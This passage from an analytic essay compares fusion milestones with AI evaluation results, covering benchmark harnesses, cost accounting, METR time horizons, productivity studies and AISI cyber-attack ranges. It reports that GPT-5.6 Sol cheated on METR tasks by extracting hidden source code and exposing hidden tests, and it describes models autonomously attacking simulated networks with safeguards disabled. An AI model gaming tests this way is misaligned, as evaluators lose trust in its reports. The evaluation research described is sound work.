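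Fission fuel was also simpler. Workers could load solid uranium into a reactor and leave it there for months, whereas a laser fusion plant uses up a precisely made fuel target with every shot.

Weapons programmes also helped fission more than they can help fusion. The wartime government wanted plutonium, which reactors make while they run, so it paid for large reactors that ran continuously. Calder Hall made electricity as well as plutonium for British weapons, and Shippingport's design grew out of work on reactors for warships. Each military purpose required something close to a power plant. Weapons scientists at NIF want single shots with good measurements, so their money has gone towards higher yields and better instruments, with very little spent on the repeated firing a power plant needs.

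Fission power might have arrived sooner. For several years after the war, governments gave bombs and submarines priority over electricity, and uranium seemed scarce. The twelve years therefore include delays that had little to do with engineering.

Other first demonstrations give a wide spread of results.

| First demonstration | Practical use | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers' powered flight, 1903 | Scheduled passenger flights, 1914 | 10 years |
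| Fission pile, 1942 | Electricity for a grid, 1954 | 12 years |
| Silicon solar cell, 1954 | Power for a satellite, 1958 | 4 years |
| The same solar cell | Electricity cheap enough to compete on the grid, 2010s | about 60 years |
| Thermonuclear explosion, 1952 | Fusion power station | none after more than 70 years |

The solar cell is a useful comparison because its physics and engineering worked almost at once. Satellite builders could pay nearly any price for a few watts, so they used it within four years. Grid customers already had cheaper electricity, so they waited decades for manufacturers to cut the cost. A laser plant that worked but sold its electricity at twice the market price would have the same problem with grid customers.

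The last row is the closest to NIF in its physics. On 31 October 1952 the United States exploded Mike, a device that used X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress its fusion fuel and released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT. Fusion had produced far more energy than the device's designers put in. In 1957 Nuckolls helped study a power station based on the same principle, which would explode half-megaton bombs in a steam-filled cavity 300 metres across inside a mountain. He found that selling the electricity could pay for the bombs and the plant. But nobody knew how long the cavity would last, and the scheme seemed to have no economic advantage over fission. Seventy years later, a laser plant faces the same questions about how long its chamber would last and whether it could compete on cost, though its explosions would be about eight million times smaller.

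These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember successes like the pile and the Wright brothers more than failures like the plan for the mountain. An average of the lags would therefore be too optimistic, and there are too few cases for it to mean much.

For laser fusion, the closest match to the Chicago pile would be a chamber that ignites one target after another at a steady rate. Even if laser fusion then developed as fast as fission did, a plant would first supply a grid about twelve years after that experiment.

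## AI results: what the score counts and what it leaves out

The December 2022 shot had a gain of 173 or about 0.01, depending on which energy goes in the denominator. AI testers have no agreed set of ratios like these, but their headline scores also depend on what they treat as part of the system and which resources they count.

*Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025) compares the two fields as industries and as races. Nobody seems to have matched their milestones measure by measure, so the pairings in the table below are new, and some of them fit badly. In the table, a harness is the software around a model in a test, such as its tools and the code that manages its working memory. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

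| Question | Fusion | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system end? | Target gain or wall-plug gain | The model in a plain harness, or in one that uses its developer's own features |
| What did the result use up? | The laser pulse, or all the electricity behind it | The successful attempt, or every attempt |
| What counts as success? | Ignition in Lawson's sense or the Academy's | Solving a task by any means, or only within the rules |
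| How dependable is it? | The best shot, or shot after shot | A 50% or an 80% time horizon |

Fusion gain divides one energy by another, so a gain of 3 means twice the return of a gain of 1.5. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. One more point on a benchmark can mean a large improvement or hardly any. A model that scores 60% may well be better than one that scores 30%, but the scores don't show that it is twice as good.

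### The model and its harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan a way to reach the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first tested about 500 members of the public, and that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The benchmark can therefore measure how quickly a model learns a game as well as whether it wins.

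A model can play only through a harness, which shows it the screen, passes on its moves and manages its memory of earlier turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction).

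| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Approximate cost, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

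Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost less. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major milestone. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, where ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage. But ARC Prize adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real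 work lacks. OpenAI's statement is only about the benchmark, so it doesn't conflict with ARC Prize's view of what a perfect score would prove.

Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

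In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that Sol had done badly because the Standard harness neither retained the model's reasoning nor allowed compaction. The complaint is reasonable, since a customer who can use those features has little reason to care how the model performs without them. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. The adapter score is more useful for choosing a product, while the Standard score is more useful for judging how much better one developer's model is than another's.

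The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is now* (2026), which offers AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch report, says Nvidia researchers raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with their own harness. This is weak evidence, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

The parallel with wall-plug gain fits only loosely. Wall-plug gain is lower than target gain because it includes the laser's losses, whereas moving from the Standard harness to the adapter raises the score because it adds a working part. In this respect the harness is more like the hohlraum, which sits outside the fuel and determines how much of the laser's energy reaches it. Improving the hohlraum is legitimate, but crediting the resulting gain to a better laser would be a mistake.

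ARC Prize comes closer to the wall-plug question when it compares Astra's costs with those of its human testers. It paid testers $115 per 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. It also calculates that running a brain on electricity would cost 0.067 cents a game, about 19,000 times less than the $12.78. The foundation considers the energy figure the closer comparison with AI. That seems doubtful, because the dollar amounts in the table are presumably prices, which have to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity.

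ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, so readers can at least find the cost easily. The Department of Energy's 2022 press release, by contrast, omitted the 300 MJ used to power the laser.

### The cost of failed attempts

Mathematics gives a closer match to wall-plug gain. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and interest from 652 unsolved problems. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

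In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. Two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models resolved none.

The test used a fixed set of conjectures and a fixed budget because developers usually announce their successes and not their failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". The list of NIF's ignition shots has the same defect. Astra also made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, it resolved five of the conjectures at least once, but that count leaves out how many attempts failed.

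| Problem | Result | Resolved in | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total, so a press release could truthfully say that an AI had resolved five important open problems for under $1,600. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, nearly 140 times as much. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of that. Much of the rest went on 56 other conjectures, where all 172 of Astra's completed attempts failed.

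The cost of a proof includes the money spent on failed attempts, just as the energy used in a NIF shot includes the electricity for its lamps. But a proof has to be found only once, whereas a power plant would waste energy on every shot. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at about $10,000 under the benchmark's rules, and think that may be modest for an important problem. The average over all attempts is about $44,000, which might still be acceptable to a mathematics department that badly wanted the answer.

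Even this unusually open account needed a correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices. Attempts that seemed to stop at the intended $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a third resolution, of problem 1, because it had cost $405. They put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches $300 per attempt. At the real prices, the run must have cost about $37,000.

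The score also understates what Astra can do in one respect, because a model has to both find an argument and translate it into Lean, a job mathematicians rarely do themselves. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Target gain has the opposite bias, since it makes a laser look better by leaving out some of the energy the laser uses.

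In September Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, described AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". They soon became more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of results, showed 17 of the 68 problems solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

Seventeen out of 68 is 25%, about eight times Astra's benchmark score, but the two percentages measure different things. The list includes solutions by anyone, with any number of attempts and any budget, and Epoch AI keeps them separate from its own fixed-budget runs. The October release therefore shows that AI can solve many more of these problems than Astra did in September, but not whether the price of a solution has fallen.

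### What counts as solving a task

Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, so the numerator in the Erdős results is hardly open to dispute. But the numerator can be disputed for software tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks so they could express a model's ability in hours of human work.

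Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps. Testers run each model about eight times on every task. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones as the logarithm of the human time increases. The curve can be written as

successes per failure = (50% horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

where *k* describes how steeply the success rate drops. A task exactly as long as the 50% horizon gives one success per failure. The horizon isn't the time a model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses. A model might need only minutes for a task that takes a person a day.

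In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it added code to its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated in the same type of harness. The measured horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

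| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates the highest to nearly seven working weeks. The middle figure has a very wide interval because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which have the most influence on the long end of the curve.

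METR's usual rule is the best of the three for anyone who wants work done as instructed. It probably underestimates what the model could do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. METR regards none of the three as robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

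Fusion has also had disputes over what counts as success, since the National Ignition Facility met Lawson's definition of ignition sixteen months before it met the Academy's. But both definitions applied to the same measurements, and physicists knew the December yield to within about 5%. Fusion has no equivalent of an AI test result that changes 24-fold depending on how cheating is treated, because a fuel capsule cannot exploit flaws in the neutron detectors.

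METR published all three figures, so here too the fuller account was available from the start. It also disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Half the time or four times in five

A 50% success rate is convenient for fitting a curve but a poor standard for most work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is reportedly 3 hours 6 minutes.

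If both figures come from the same curve, they determine its steepness, *k*. An 80% success rate means four successes per failure, and 16 hours is 5.2 times 3 hours 6 minutes, so *k* is about 0.84. The formula then gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
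| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 99% row is very uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is an example of Lewis's complaint about scales.

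The human times add another uncertainty, because METR usually treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The estimated rate of progress is more certain, because the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

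The gap between the two horizons is more like the variation in yield between NIF's shots of the same design than the gap between NIF's single shots and a power plant firing ten times a second. For both AI and a power plant, one success is worth little unless many others follow. But the power plant's firing rate is a problem of speed, which is not what holds AI back here. NIF has to wait for its glass to cool between shots, while a company can run many copies of a model at once.

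Failures also have different consequences in fusion and AI. A laser fusion plant can tolerate some failed targets because its output depends on the average yield. An AI system's failures average out in the same way only if somebody can detect them easily. A failed Lean proof wastes the resources used on the attempt but does no further harm, whereas faulty software can look finished. If a project needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time with nobody checking, the project succeeds about 11% of the time.

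Retrying a failed task also helps less than a 50% horizon might suggest, because the figure is an average over tasks. A model may succeed every time on half of them and never on the rest. Astra's Erdős results were close to that pattern. It resolved problem 74 in all six attempts, but 56 other conjectures remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts.

### Tasks without an automatic check

Software tests and Lean proofs also both let a computer check whether an answer is right. Developers can train models more easily on such tasks, so scores based on them may overstate how well models do other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, addresses this problem, and its full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

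Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. FrontierMath Erdős also leaves out this kind of judgement because it supplies the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part.

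In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in ordinary technical work than METR's chart implies. He reports that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. His evidence comes from real work, which METR's task set can only approximate. But it covers few companies and includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which he says has not released data of similar detail and quality.

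## AI results: nearness to use and to danger

NIF passed breakeven in December 2022, and nobody has yet sold electricity from laser fusion. Some people expect a similar gap between AI records and practical use. They think test scores are well ahead of anything in finished products or company accounts. Others think the comparison is misleading because a developer can copy a model as soon as it works, and scores have climbed faster than experts expected.

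### Code written and software shipped

Software is a good place to look for AI's practical effects because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves records. MIT Sloan reports that developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of that gain reaches users, based on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The economists used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each programmer first used an AI tool. They then compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI already.

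The paper distinguishes autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three, ordered from the smallest unit of output to the largest.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
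| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Much of the gain was lost between writing code and releasing it, just as NIF loses energy between its capacitors and its fuel, though the cause is different. People still have to review the code, merge it and decide what to ship, and those steps have sped up much less than writing code has.

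Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code can hardly make up for missing human effort. If the two carry equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), the formula for one stage is

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed, three times as much code raises that stage's output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

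The same data also offer some support for the opposing view. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the newer tools have roughly tripled that effect. If later tools also take over the reviewing, the limit on releases could rise quickly.

More releases also don't necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

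The economists couldn't observe software that companies write for their own use. That gap may be large, because 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature that they could now build themselves with AI.

A randomised trial would be stronger evidence than matched records, but such trials are becoming hard to run. METR (2026) reports that its first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR started a larger trial that August but later judged the data unreliable, because more and more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who declined probably included many whom AI helped most, so the trial would have understated the benefit.

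### Company profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of AI agents spread quickly among large companies. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

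In the survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to operating profit, about the same share as the year before, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

Profits from AI could have grown even though the 37% figure stayed flat, because it counts organisations with any gain, whatever its size. But a stricter measure in the same survey hasn't grown either. Only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. If profits from AI were rising generally, more organisations should have crossed the 5% line. All these figures are the respondents' own estimates, though, and AI's share of a company's profit is hard to isolate.

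### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which raised fears that they could help beginners acquire dangerous biological skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

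Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is very little evidence about whether AI helped or hurt. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the group without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI users came to think less of AI's help, while the people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

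Written tests had therefore poorly predicted what beginners could do with the models. Beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and some of the work requires manual skill. The participants also had a stocked laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, so even those who finished had not shown they could carry out such a project alone.

### Old models and fast-rising scores

All these studies describe models that newer ones have since overtaken. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the McKinsey survey closed three months before GPT-6 Astra appeared. This delay would hardly matter in fusion, because NIF still uses the laser it had in 2022. Building another NIF would take years, while copying a model takes only a file transfer and enough chips to run it. Software also doesn't need anything like the twelve years of construction between the first fission pile and the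 first nuclear power for a grid.

AI scores on mathematics benchmarks can rise quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of problems with known answers, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

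The two percentages come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't explain the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best early model would have solved only about 9% of the rest. But research is still harder than getting a full score on problems with known answers. In the same month, Astra resolved two of 68 open Erdős conjectures under a fixed budget.

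Experts have underestimated this progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys specialists and people with outstanding forecasting records, concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially too cautious. Because this conclusion is based on benchmarks, it doesn't establish whether the experts are also too cautious about practical effects.

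The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

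Forecasts of practical effects, by contrast, have tended to be too high. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted far more successes than the novices achieved. Tinkoff and colleagues also compare last year's expectations about jobs with what respondents now report.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | Two solved it |
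| 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% did |
| 12% of novices without AI will complete them | 6.6% did |
| AI will reduce the organisation's workforce within a year (32% of respondents in 2025) | About half that share reported a reduction |

Four forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, and the laboratory forecasts need careful interpretation. The forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so part of their error came from underestimating the difficulty of the work. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's results are too uncertain to rule that out. Still, the table suggests that both sides can be right about the experts, because people can underestimate what a model will score next year and overestimate what its users will achieve with it.

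### What customers pay

Customers already pay for AI, which is the best evidence that it won't face a delay like fusion's. Fusion companies have raised money from investors and signed contracts to supply electricity in the future, but they have no electricity to deliver yet.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) puts it at almost $70 billion in late September. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July.

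Both of the later figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI's looks especially uncertain. In mid-August, The Business Times ran the headline *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Sales may have grown by as much as three-quarters in under seven weeks, or the two reports may have measured different things. An annualised figure also rests on the assumption that customers will keep buying at the latest rate.

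Even at half these values, revenue would have grown quickly. This growth shows that buyers expect AI to be worth the price, and many have now had time to find out whether it is. But this revenue is a cost to the buyers, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs limit their use of AI, though most planned to invest more. Revenue has grown while the share of firms with higher profits has stayed flat, which could mean that the benefit takes time to appear or that it goes to workers and customers. It could also mean that some buyers are paying in the hope of a future benefit, as fusion's investors are.

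### When one success is enough

How close a result is to use depends on the intended use. This was true of fusion before it was true of AI. The thermonuclear device of 1952 had to work only once, and a weapons laboratory can learn from a single NIF shot, but a power plant has to keep igniting targets all day.

An attacker on a computer network is in the same position as the weapons laboratory. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

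AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. However, the newer version also solved a second simulated network that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

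Few customers would rely on a product that failed in seven attempts out of ten. For an attacker who can keep trying, the relevant figure is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts. The next table compares that with the chance that every attempt works.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
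|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | practically none |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 95% | practically certain | 60% |

A model that succeeds 30% of the time is nearly useless for a job in which ten things must go right, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. A model with a low score can therefore be far from dependable use and already close to causing harm.

The formula is for independent attempts, but attempts on one network may all fail for the same reason, in which case repetition gains little. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can instead move on to another.

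The argument also depends on attempts being quick and inexpensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's December tests cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. In Hong's laboratory, an attempt took a person up to eight weeks and needed specialised equipment, so the advantage of repetition is much weaker in biology. The success rate alone doesn't measure the danger from AI there either, because some novices finished without AI, and it increases the danger only by the number of additional novices who finish with its help.

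### The missing defenders

The usual objection to results like these is that a simulation has no real defenders, as AISI itself noted in April. "The Last Ones" had no security team or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

Detection changes the arithmetic because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose that after each failure there is a chance *d* that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. Then

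chance of eventual success = *p* ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of eventual success is 81% if defenders catch one failure in ten, 46% if they catch half, and 32% if they catch nine in ten. Good detection removes nearly all the benefit of retrying, but it can't lower the chance below 30% unless defenders also interrupt attacks in progress, and the simulation had no defenders to do that. How much a competent team would lower the 30% is unknown.

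Zero Energy was partly an answer to this objection. Its network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, so neither needed repeated attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it (counts from Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

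The conditions were still easier than they should have been. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first having to break in, although the models had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' built-in protections. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

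AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That is reasonable for the models, which might perform better with better tools or a larger budget, but it doesn't mean that an attack on a real company would succeed at least as often. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

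Another evaluation supports his caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model's average success rate was 100% on network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion tasks, up from 51%. If the evasion tasks resemble evading a real security team, the newer model improved much less at the skill that Zero Energy left untested than at the ones it measured.

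Real attacks offer some evidence. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget says that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. These organisations presumably had defenders. But the evidence is hard to interpret because the reports don't say how much of the work AI did, and "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a better-written email to a whole intrusion.

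Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had several of them search a test version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several real flaws, including one in the cloud setup that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Repeated attempts help defenders as well as attackers, because a model has to find each flaw only once.

The defenders then have to repair every serious flaw before an attacker finds one. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Attackers have no review process to wait for, but defenders will be delayed if people must still check and install each repair. Demirer and colleagues found the same kind of delay between writing software and releasing it.
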